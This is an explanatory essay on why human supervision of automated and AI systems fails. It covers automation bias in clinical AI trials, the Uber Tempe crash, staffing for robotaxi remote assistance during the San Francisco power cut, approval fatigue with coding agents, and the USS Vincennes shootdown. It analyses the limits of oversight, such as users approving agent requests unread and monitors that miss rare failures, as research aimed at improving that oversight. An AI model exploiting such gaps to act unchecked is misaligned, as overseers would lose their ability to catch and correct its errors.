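Most experiments on supervision are hard to apply directly to a usually reliable AI, because researchers need many errors to get a usable result and so often make the AI wrong in a quarter or more of the cases. A supervisor who catches 80% of those errors might catch a much smaller share if the AI failed once in 10,000 cases. The studies of clinicians who receive wrong AI advice probably overestimate detection in this respect, although their participants also had little time to get to know the system.

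### Deferring to a machine that is usually right

A supervisor may look at an error and accept it because it comes from the machine, which is called automation bias. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a clear demonstration by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

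Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists coped considerably better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The exact figures do not carry over to practice, because the suggestions did not come from a real AI and their 30% error rate was higher than a hospital would knowingly tolerate.

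One possible remedy is to make clinicians form their own judgment before they see the AI's answer, a technique called cognitive forcing. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested it in a randomised trial with an AI that got steadily worse. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, but the group consisted of 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced physicians.

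Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that it was right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the heart sound also came from a different recording than the audio, as an additional sign of a severe malfunction. Half of the participants saw the AI's verdict before they heard the sound. The other half classified the sound first, then saw the verdict and could change their answer.

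Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants accepted 42% of its errors. Forming a judgment first (cognitive forcing) did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, those who did so were right about 52% of the sounds, compared with 65% in the other group. That gap is based on only ten sounds per person, so it is weak evidence that cognitive forcing does harm.

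In the group that answered first, participants' accuracy at judging heart sounds before they saw the AI's verdict did not fall significantly over the four blocks. But their confidence in those answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% led participants to doubt themselves when they disagreed with it. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, though 18 said they had noticed a change when the researchers asked directly.

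In the first block, when the AI performed well, the same participants made the opposite mistake of trusting it too little. The AI was right on 90% of the sounds, and the participants were right on 81%. They must have overruled between 10% and 21% of its correct answers, depending on how often they caught its single error.

In the last three blocks, the supervisors did better than the AI alone, and in the final one they reached 58% accuracy when the AI's accuracy was zero. But they did worse than people without any AI. Schlicker and colleagues treat doing better than the AI and doing better than unaided people as two separate standards for successful oversight.

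The trial's blocks always came in the same order, so other effects of time could have contributed to the result. A real system would also rarely go from 90% to zero within 40 cases. Participants could replay each recording as often as they liked but could not examine a patient, whereas real clinicians would have less time and more information.

The participants had little besides their own hearing to judge the AI by. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found that physicians could fail to learn even when they received immediate feedback on every case. In two experiments, 105 and 118 physicians decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision, the physicians found out whether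 the patient had recovered.

In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated how effective the drug was for each group on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
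| Useful drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Useful drug: average effectiveness rating | 70 | 51 | 50 for both groups |
| Worthless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Worthless drug: average effectiveness rating | 68 | 47 | 0 for both groups |

The physicians probably missed the error because of their own decisions about whom to treat. A physician who followed the labels in the second experiment treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw most of them recover. That left only about seven untreated patients from whom the physician could learn that people recovered just as often without the drug. Feedback is therefore less useful when the AI's advice determines which evidence the supervisor sees. In the first experiment, physicians who considered the AI more reliable or had a more positive view of AI were not significantly more likely to follow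 the labels, so scepticism offered no obvious protection.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that trusting a classification may be sensible when you know nothing else about a disease. They recruited physicians online and did not say whether anyone had validated the AI. But 60 patients should have been enough to make the physicians doubt a drug that did nothing.

Automation bias also occurs when the AI helps on balance. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, a 2026 study, junior physicians used written reports to classify fatty deposits in neck arteries. With help from the DeepSeek-R1 model, they made their most common error in 21 readings, down from 88. But in 33 of 800 readings (4.1%), they were right without the AI and wrong with it. Most of these were borderline cases, in which the report was ambiguous or the deposit had features of two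 categories.

The evidence on whether experience helps is mixed. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation in breast imaging, found a strong protective effect of more advanced training (odds ratio 0.09), but it included only 20 residents. In the heart-sound trial, neither work experience nor self-rated skill changed the results. Experience probably helps most when it gives the supervisor a firm independent view of the case, as it may have for the senior radiologists.

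People who supervise AI agents have their own reasons to defer. An agent may ask for permission so often that its user stops reading the requests, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls "approval fatigue". Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and usually work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a mistake, which are the cases the supervisor is there to catch.

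### Do unused skills fade?

The most widely discussed medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen. The tool was then on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

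The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, while doctors got used to the tool. The 19 doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before the introduction and 22.4% (145 of 648) after it. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

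This was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may therefore have differed in ways the researchers could not measure, and busier doctors may have worked faster. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long the doctors spent examining the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find.

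Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. This second difference was not statistically significant, but a helpful tool should have raised the rate. The doctors may have become less careful even when the AI was helping them. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, in which case loss of skill would explain only part of the decline, or none of it. The centres with the highest rates beforehand also had larger drops than the others, as you would expect if their earlier results had been partly luck. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed.

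Even if exposure to AI did cause the decline, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Doctors with decades of practice seem unlikely to lose much skill in three months while still doing nearly half of their colonoscopies unaided. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. Such a change in effort and attention might be quicker to reverse than a loss of skill.

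By contrast, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found that detection without AI did not decline over three years at a single centre that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. The analysis included 4,712 matched patients. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas stayed good, and the weaker ones showed no significant change. This study was also observational, so neither result is conclusive.

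The tools can also improve detection while they are working. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' facilities. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where AI became available and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% elsewhere. A hospital could reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill for such a gain if the AI were almost always available. The loss matters more for a supervisor, who has to perform well when the AI is wrong or has stopped working. Measuring this loss would require randomised trials that also test doctors without AI, which Budzyń and colleagues call for.

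### How inattention and design combined in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and a safety driver at the wheel was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

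The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 70 kilometres an hour. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path. It detected the imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before taking emergency action, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The warning therefore sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

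The safety driver failed at the first step, noticing the problem. The driver had been looking down towards a mobile phone for about five seconds and looked up roughly one second before the impact, too late to stop. At that speed, a driver who brakes at 7 metres per second squared has to start about 1.4 seconds before reaching the obstacle. The available time, measured from the car's first detection, was about 4.2 seconds. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

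The investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but they also held Uber's management partly responsible. The company had no adequate way to deal with complacency. Some months earlier, it had cut the crew from two people to one, which left nobody to notice when the driver's attention lapsed. Cameras recorded the drivers, but managers seldom checked the recordings.

The car's design also made the driver's attention more important. The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber disabled them whenever its software was driving so that the two systems would not interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its own system active. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to less than 16 kilometres an hour before impact in the other three. Uber's software would not brake at full strength if that could only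 soften a collision rather than prevent it. In those cases, it was designed to sound a warning, slow down gradually and leave the rest to the driver.

The driver's phone use was a serious breach of duty, and human psychology did not make the crash unavoidable. But Uber had removed other protections and relied on one person's continuous attention during long, uneventful drives. It had also delayed the software's response to reduce needless braking, which left the driver to react with almost no warning. The crash shows that a legal duty to watch and a foot near the brake are not enough, but a single case cannot establish how often safety drivers miss failures.

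### Why a safer AI can be harder to supervise

As an AI system improves, its supervisor sees fewer failures, trusts it more and gets less practice at taking over. The remaining failures may also be harder to recognise, because engineers tend to fix the obvious ones first. Bainbridge describes a related problem in automatic control, where a controller may compensate for a developing fault so well that the readings look normal until it can no longer cope. By the time the operator takes over, the plant is already out of control. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

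A supervisor can therefore miss a larger share of failures as the number of failures falls. People are safer overall only if the number of failures falls faster than the missed share rises. The table gives a hypothetical example.

| Failures per year | Share that the supervisor misses | Failures that cause harm | Failures that the supervisor stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 |
| 20 | 60% | 12 | 8 |
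| 5 | 90% | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 98% | about 1 | 0.02 |

Making the AI five times safer causes slightly more harm in this example, because the supervisor's attention declines faster than the failure rate. Making it 20 times safer cuts the harm by more than half, even though the supervisor now stops almost no failures. The supervisor can't miss more failures than occur, so once the AI fails fewer than ten times a year, there are fewer harmful failures than the original ten, however inattentive the supervisor becomes.

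The greatest danger is therefore in an intermediate range of reliability. It is hard to say how wide that range is for a real system, because the experiments have not measured how detection changes as failures go from common to extremely rare. A company that relies on old data can also underestimate the number of harmful failures. If it assumed that the supervisor would still miss only 10% of failures after the first improvement, it would expect two harmful failures a year when there would actually be 12.

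### When people still catch failures

People catch failures well under some conditions. Participants in the 1993 flight simulation did so when monitoring was their only task. When they had other work too, they monitored better if the automation's reliability varied. Returning control to the operator from time to time also prevents complacency, according to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which describes the evidence for this as well established. An operator who has just controlled the process by hand presumably also knows more about its current state.

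How a system fails also affects whether people notice. A pump that stops suddenly is easier to notice than one that gradually loses pressure, which is why Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. But a sign that seems obvious to a designer may not be enough. In the heart-sound trial, participants did not reliably reject the AI despite the mismatch between sound and picture, perhaps because they were concentrating on the diagnosis rather than on whether the equipment worked.

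Supervisors should also be better at detecting failures if they have evidence that does not come from the AI, as a nurse at the bedside does, and know how to interpret it. A remote supervisor who sees only the AI's own summary cannot check it against other evidence, even if asked to be more vigilant.

Short spells of undivided attention, regular practice and a direct view of the situation all take up a person's time, so they become harder to maintain with every system that person has to supervise. They are much easier to provide for a nurse with one patient than for someone who watches a fleet of vehicles.

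## How many AI systems can one person supervise?

It costs less to have one person supervise a fleet than to put someone beside every machine, so companies want each supervisor to handle as many systems as possible. Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate at once the fan-out. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple formula for it in 2003:

Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

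Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up to that level. Suppose a warehouse robot works alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help. During those 9 minutes the operator can help nine other robots, so the fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, is 10.

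This works only if the robots need help one after another and the operator is always ready for the next one. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2008), who studied people controlling several drones, therefore added waiting time:

Fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A robot's waiting time includes the time when the operator is helping another robot, hasn't noticed the problem, or is working out what this one was doing. If the warehouse robot waits 2 minutes in total, the fan-out falls from 10 to 4. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulations, waiting times cut the predicted number of drones per person by up to 67%, mainly because operators had lost situation awareness. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator dealt only with exceptions, the predicted number fell by 36%.

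### How queues form

Large fleets usually share a team of supervisors. Suppose each of 3,000 vehicles needs one minute of help an hour. That makes 3,000 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep 50 people constantly busy. The team needs more than 50 people because requests arrive irregularly, and people who are always busy have no spare time to clear a backlog. If requests are random and independent, the standard queueing formula shows that almost four in ten requests would have to wait with 55 people on duty, compared with about one in 200 with 70 people.

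Sharing requests across the team reduces waiting. If each of the 70 people supervised only their own 43 vehicles, about two-thirds of requests would have to wait, because one supervisor might have three requests while a colleague had none. The average wait would be nearly two minutes. But when requests are shared, the person who answers doesn't know what the vehicle has been doing.

The 70 people can handle ordinary fluctuations in requests, but not a tripling. That would create enough work for 150 people, and the backlog would at first grow by about 80 vehicles a minute. If vehicles stop while they wait, they send no new requests, so the queue stops growing once about 1,600 of the 3,000 have stopped. Each vehicle that sends a new request then waits about 22 minutes. Even after the request rate returns to normal, the team needs about three-quarters of an hour to clear the queue.

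### Advice and remote driving

Remote staff can help a robotaxi in two ways. A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle, so they can handle only one at a time and need a nearly instant video connection. A remote adviser answers a question or suggests a path, and the vehicle's software decides whether and how to follow the advice. One adviser can help many vehicles in an hour.

Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and six other companies described their remote staff in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. Most let these staff only give advice, but Tesla's may drive a vehicle at up to 10 miles an hour (16 kilometres an hour) after everything else has failed. Waymo, which operates the largest US robotaxi fleet, has a tool that lets staff prompt a stopped vehicle to move from a fast road onto the hard shoulder at 2 miles an hour. By February 2026 it had used the tool only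 in training.

The companies stress that their vehicles reject unsafe advice, but this is only partial protection. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo vehicle that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote adviser gave it incorrect information. Software can probably reject a path that leads into a cyclist more easily than a wrong answer to a question it asked because it was unsure.

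### What robotaxi companies disclose

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one person for every 43 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The true ratio is uncertain because some vehicles are always charging or parked, and the 70 include a specialist team that deals with collisions and the police.

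All seven companies refused to disclose how often staff help their vehicles, but Waymo's other figures give a rough upper limit on staff time per trip. Waymo has 70 people on duty at any time, which adds up to 11,760 hours a week, while its fleet makes more than 400,000 trips and drives more than four million miles. Even without breaks, staff can spend at most about 1.8 minutes on the average trip, and each hour of their time covers about 340 miles. If Waymo's vehicles needed help as often as Cruise's once did, every 2.5 to 5 miles, staff would have only 26 to 53 seconds per request. They must either answer very quickly or, more likely, receive fewer requests per mile than Cruise's staff did.

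Waymo argues in its letter that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its vehicles drive, because the vehicles resolve the vast majority before anyone answers. This is reasonable for normal operation, but a supervisor's workload depends on how many requests the vehicles leave unresolved, and that number can change within minutes.

The requests vary widely. Some Waymo staff check whether a car is empty or clean, while others suggest a path around an obstacle. Aurora's staff help with unusual road closures. Tesla's staff can reboot a system, unlock a door or change a destination. At Motional, the share of remote interactions that concerned unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% in 2026, because the vehicles had become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. Improvements like this lengthen the neglect time. They may also lengthen the average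 interaction, if engineers fix the simple problems first and leave the harder ones to people.

Senator Markey's office was particularly concerned about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between a vehicle and the remote staff. Waymo reports a median of 150 milliseconds each way for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. Other companies reported averages between 80 and 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility reported a worst case of 500. Research cited by the office suggests that 300 milliseconds can already make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a limit for remote advice. When a vehicle is standing still, an extra tenth of a second hardly matters compared with the wait for a free adviser, which can be thousands of times longer.

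Waymo says that staff respond when a vehicle sends a request, normally within seconds, and do not continuously monitor any vehicle. They provide handover but not error detection, which is partly why one person can cover 43 vehicles. The ratio therefore does not show how many vehicles one person could watch for errors that the software misses.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a vehicle sends remote staff a request to confirm that it may proceed and waits for the answer.

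Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Some traffic lights were dark from noon, but the fleet had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above usual and answers took longer. Some vehicles stood at dark junctions while they waited, which worsened the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and began to park the vehicles or call them back.

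The vehicles handled most junctions correctly. They crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area. Many vehicles must have stopped more than once, although some accounts have treated the stops as 1,500 stranded vehicles. Some of the stops did not involve traffic lights, and more than 96% ended when the vehicle drove on by itself.

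The remaining stops took much more work. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve vehicles at least 63 times. If each retrieval took 45 minutes, together they would have taken as much work as about 2,800 one-minute requests. A staffing plan that counts only remote advice leaves this work out.

Emergency services also had to wait for Waymo's staff. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes 31 calls from emergency dispatchers to Waymo's hotline, which took 2 hours and 36 minutes in total. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stalled vehicle stopped an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building.

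The city identified 42 incidents with driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. This fits the queueing example, since a backlog lasts longer than the surge that caused it. The city's figures are probably too low, because its staff put emergencies before record-keeping. The figures also can't show exactly how much of the disruption Waymo caused, since the power cut would have held up traffic anyway.

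One cause made many of the vehicles need help at the same time, whereas ordinary queueing formulas assume that one vehicle's problem makes another's no more likely. In San Francisco, the same power cut darkened hundreds of junctions, increased congestion and brought in calls from emergency services. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, pointed out that stalled robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. Staff who deal with each vehicle separately may then fail to clear a street, because the vehicles have to move in the right order.

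Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the outage looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the vehicles. The distinction is useful but not clear-cut, because the software produced the requests, and managers decided how many people would answer them and when to suspend the service. Cummings, who had helped add waiting time to the fan-out formula, argued that regulators should control how companies use remote assistance (Insurance Journal, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

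Waymo has since set up alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. Its staff can also mark a whole region as having a power cut, which gives every vehicle there that information at once and reduces the number of requests. This is better than hiring enough people to answer the same question hundreds of times, but it only works for kinds of events that somebody has anticipated. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), published eight months after the power cut, reports that Waymo's vehicles were still meeting situations for which they had no script.

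### Keeping a person with every vehicle

Some companies avoid the queue by keeping an employee with each vehicle. Motional typically does so, according to Markey's office. Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. An employee can also follow in a second car. The table compares these arrangements with remote advice.

| Arrangement | Vehicles per person on duty | If the software misses a danger | If many vehicles need help at once |
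|---|---|---|---|
| Employee in the vehicle | 1 | May intervene, if attentive and able to reach the controls | Every vehicle has its own helper |
| Employee in a car behind | 1 | May see the danger, but can act only with a remote stop button | Can walk to the stalled vehicle and move it |
| Remote advisers who answer requests | About 43 at Waymo | Nobody is watching | Vehicles wait in a queue |

A power cut would hardly strain the first arrangement, because each vehicle has its own helper. But 3,000 vehicles would need 3,000 people on duty instead of 70. Each person would also spend long hours watching a machine that seldom fails, as the safety driver in Tempe did.

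Keeping a safety monitor in the vehicle makes most sense while a company is still learning how its vehicles fail, since the monitor is less useful once failures are rare. A company that replaces its monitors with remote advisers also needs a field team that can reach stalled vehicles quickly.

### Approving what software agents do

AI agents that change live systems pose the same problem at a much faster pace. An agent may edit a company's code, delete files or move money, and can act again within seconds. The usual safeguard is to make it ask for permission.

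Suppose an agent works for 6 seconds between requests, and its user needs 30 seconds to check each one properly. The fan-out is 6/30 + 1, or 1.2, so one person can barely supervise a single agent. Each hour, the agent completes 100 actions and takes up 50 minutes of the user's time. If a new version needs only 1 second between requests, it completes 116 actions an hour. It works six times as fast but produces only 16% more, because it spends nearly all its time waiting for the user. The user can remove the delay by approving requests without reading them, and has an incentive to do so.

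Thirty seconds may also be too little time to judge one action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that a user may have to follow the agent's reasoning, the tools it chose, the instructions it gave them and its exchanges with other software. Agents produce this material quickly and spread it over many places, and some of it disappears before anyone can review it. The user must also know the subject well enough to foresee the action's effects. Most users are trying to do their own work at the same time.

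Figures from ordinary use suggest that people move away from approving each step individually. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those actions may have been fine, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. To tell whether users were checking the requests, we would need to know how many of the harmful ones they refused.

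Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretch of work that follows a user's message) compared with 5% for new users. In Baum and Laux's terms, the experienced users were replacing a gate with a switch. They may have interrupted more because they had become better at recognising when an agent was going wrong, or because their longer and harder tasks required more correction.

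Asking for approval less often lengthens the neglect time. If the agent in the example needs approval for only one action in 20, it works for about 2 minutes between requests, and the fan-out rises to 5. But a user who has been busy with four other agents must first find out what this one was doing. If that takes another minute, the fan-out falls to 2.3. The method also depends on choosing the right action to submit for approval, because nobody checks the other 19 beforehand.

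Zhu and Cai (2026) warn in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that an agent's 50% time horizon does not show its neglect time, which is how long it can safely run unattended. The 50% time horizon is a common measure of the length of tasks an agent can complete. It is the time people need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. If an agent has a 10-hour horizon and its chance of failure is constant throughout a task, it has a 1% chance of failing on work that takes a person just under 9 minutes. Even a 1% chance of failure could be far too high for a payment system.

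The safe neglect time also depends on what the agent can change. Zhu and Cai note that a narrow coding agent may be easier to check than a more capable agent that operates an account through its screen, because the coding agent's work has automatic tests and a record of every edit. A user could reasonably leave the coding agent alone all afternoon and reverse its mistakes later. An agent that can send money needs closer supervision even if it makes fewer mistakes, because a payment may be impossible to recover.

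Reviewing records afterwards comes too late to stop an action, but it scales much better than approval because reviewers can choose a sample and work at their own pace. The tutors whom Faas and colleagues followed found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback made any difference. A filter that let them choose which conversations to review made the task more interesting, but they still doubted the effect of their feedback.

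Software agents can also need help all at once. Suppose a company runs 200 agents, each of which needs 3 minutes of help every two hours. That is enough work to keep five people busy, and the company employs seven. If a database fails and every agent asks for help at the same moment, the seven people would need almost an hour and a half to clear the 600 minutes of work. Pausing all 200 agents with one command would be much faster, provided the agents can stop halfway through a task without leaving the data inconsistent.

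### Staffing for the worst hour

Average demand is a poor basis for staffing because rare peaks barely affect it. Suppose a fleet needs 50 people in every hour of the year except ten, when it needs 150. The average is 50.1, so a manager who looked only at that figure would see no reason to prepare for the ten peak hours, when delays may do the most harm.

A better starting point is the largest group of systems that one event could affect. If all of them need help at the same moment, the number of people required is roughly:

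Staff = systems that need help at once × interaction time / longest acceptable wait

Suppose a power cut stops 600 vehicles and each needs one minute of advice. A company needs 60 people to advise them all within 10 minutes, or 300 to do it within 2 minutes. A company with 70 people and a 2-minute limit should ensure that no single event can stop more than 140 vehicles. These figures exclude calls from passengers and emergency services, which increase at the same time and need their own staff.

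California's new rules set legal deadlines for handling some of these peaks. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local officials can also order driverless vehicles to leave an emergency zone within two minutes, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. If 100 vehicles were in the zone and each needed a minute of one person's advice, meeting that deadline would take 50 people, though it may take none if the vehicles can leave by themselves.

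Waymo served 13 metropolitan areas by September 2026 (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). Serving more cities helps a shared remote team when a power cut in one city coincides with a quiet evening in the others. But a faulty software update or a failed communications network could affect every city at once, so the largest possible peak in demand for help grows with the whole fleet. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to disclose the ratio of remote staff to vehicles or when the company would increase its capacity to respond, so outsiders can't check which peaks it has prepared for.

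Few companies will keep 300 people on duty just to cover ten hours a year. They can instead reduce the number of systems that need help at once, shorten each interaction or make it safe for a system to wait longer. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and offers fewer robotaxis when they are overstretched. Such a limit has to take effect early, because the vehicles already on the road will still need help.

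## Does a human in the loop make weapons safer?

A robotaxi that gets no answer from its remote staff can usually stop and wait until somebody is free. A warship has no such safe option when an unidentified aircraft heads towards it, because holding fire may let an attacker through and firing may kill everybody on an airliner. The crew may have only minutes or seconds to choose. Their enemy is also trying to deceive them and their equipment, which probably makes air defence the hardest test of human supervision.

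Deception weakens the evidence a supervisor relies on. Airliners transmit a civilian identification code and fly along known corridors, but an attacker can do both as a disguise. This lowers what signal detection theory calls sensitivity, which here is the supervisor's ability to tell hostile aircraft from harmless ones. Silence is ambiguous too, because a pilot who doesn't answer radio warnings may be hostile or may be listening to another frequency.

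### From detection to firing

The table shows the usual steps, although the details vary between weapons.

| Step | What the machine does | What a person can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Stores the rules it will apply | Choose the area, the kinds of target and the degree of automation, and give friendly aircraft safe routes |
| Detection and tracking | Finds an object by radar and follows its path | Compare the track with other sensors or a flight timetable |
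| Identification | Labels the object by its movement and its reply to a coded query | Correct the label, ask other units or radio a warning |
| Decision to fire | Recommends firing, or fires by itself in automatic mode | Approve, refuse or override |
| Interception | Guides the missile to the target | Very little, because only seconds remain |

The coded query is called IFF, for "identification friend or foe". MIT Technology Review explains that in the US Army's Patriot missile system, the computers' conclusions appear as icons on the operator's screen. The operator therefore sees an interpretation of the radar data and needs other evidence to dispute it.

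A person who intervenes early has time to think but doesn't know what will turn up. If they wait, they know more about the particular aircraft but have little time to check it. *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (Davidovic, 2022) describes two US systems that handle this differently. One is CODE, a project for groups of drones under one supervisor. In a search-and-destroy mission, the supervisor makes three decisions: drawing a box around the search area, confirming each target and accepting the plan of attack.

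Aegis, a naval system that can engage more than 100 targets at once, relies more on decisions made in advance. The ship's commander chooses settings, called doctrines, that let the system act more autonomously against some threats than others. For example, a commander could allow automatic fire at fast missiles but require approval to fire at anything that might be an aircraft.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

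On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles. All 290 people on board died, according to Time's *Blaming men not machines*.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) explains why the crew expected an attack. Military aircraft also used the airfield, Iran had recently moved F-14s there, and intelligence reports had warned of an operation that weekend. The airliner was 27 minutes late. It flew three or four miles from the centre line of its 20-mile-wide corridor and didn't answer the ship's warnings.

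An operator then queried the aircraft's identity and received a military code associated with Iranian F-14s. The code may have come from an aircraft on the ground, because the operator had aimed the query at the airfield and the query's range did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away. The ship's main radar system recorded only a civilian code for Flight 655.

In the last minute or so, a crew member repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and gaining speed, although Aegis had correctly recorded that it was climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed the reports on without looking at the display in front of him, which would have shown the error at once. The captain's large screens couldn't show altitude in real time.

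The crew had 7 minutes and 5 seconds between detection and the decision to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, knew of the possible threat for about four of those minutes, while directing the battle with the gunboats, and had less than a minute for the final decision. But checking the altitude would have taken a few seconds, so the crew had time to catch that error. A psychiatrist and a physiologist who assisted the investigators suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, meaning that people who are sure of what is happening may unconsciously reject information that doesn't fit.

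Several people supported the report of a descent, but the investigators couldn't tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently. This matters because adding people to the loop provides much less protection when they all rely on the same report. Suppose four people each misread a display one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all four will be wrong one time in 10,000. If three of them repeat what the fourth shouts, all four will be wrong one time in ten.

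Misreading may not be the whole explanation. *The Vicennes incident* examines whether the crew confused the airliner's computer-assigned track number with that of another aircraft. If so, someone could have read out an accurate altitude for the wrong aircraft, and the error would be due partly to how Aegis labelled its targets and partly to the person who read the label.

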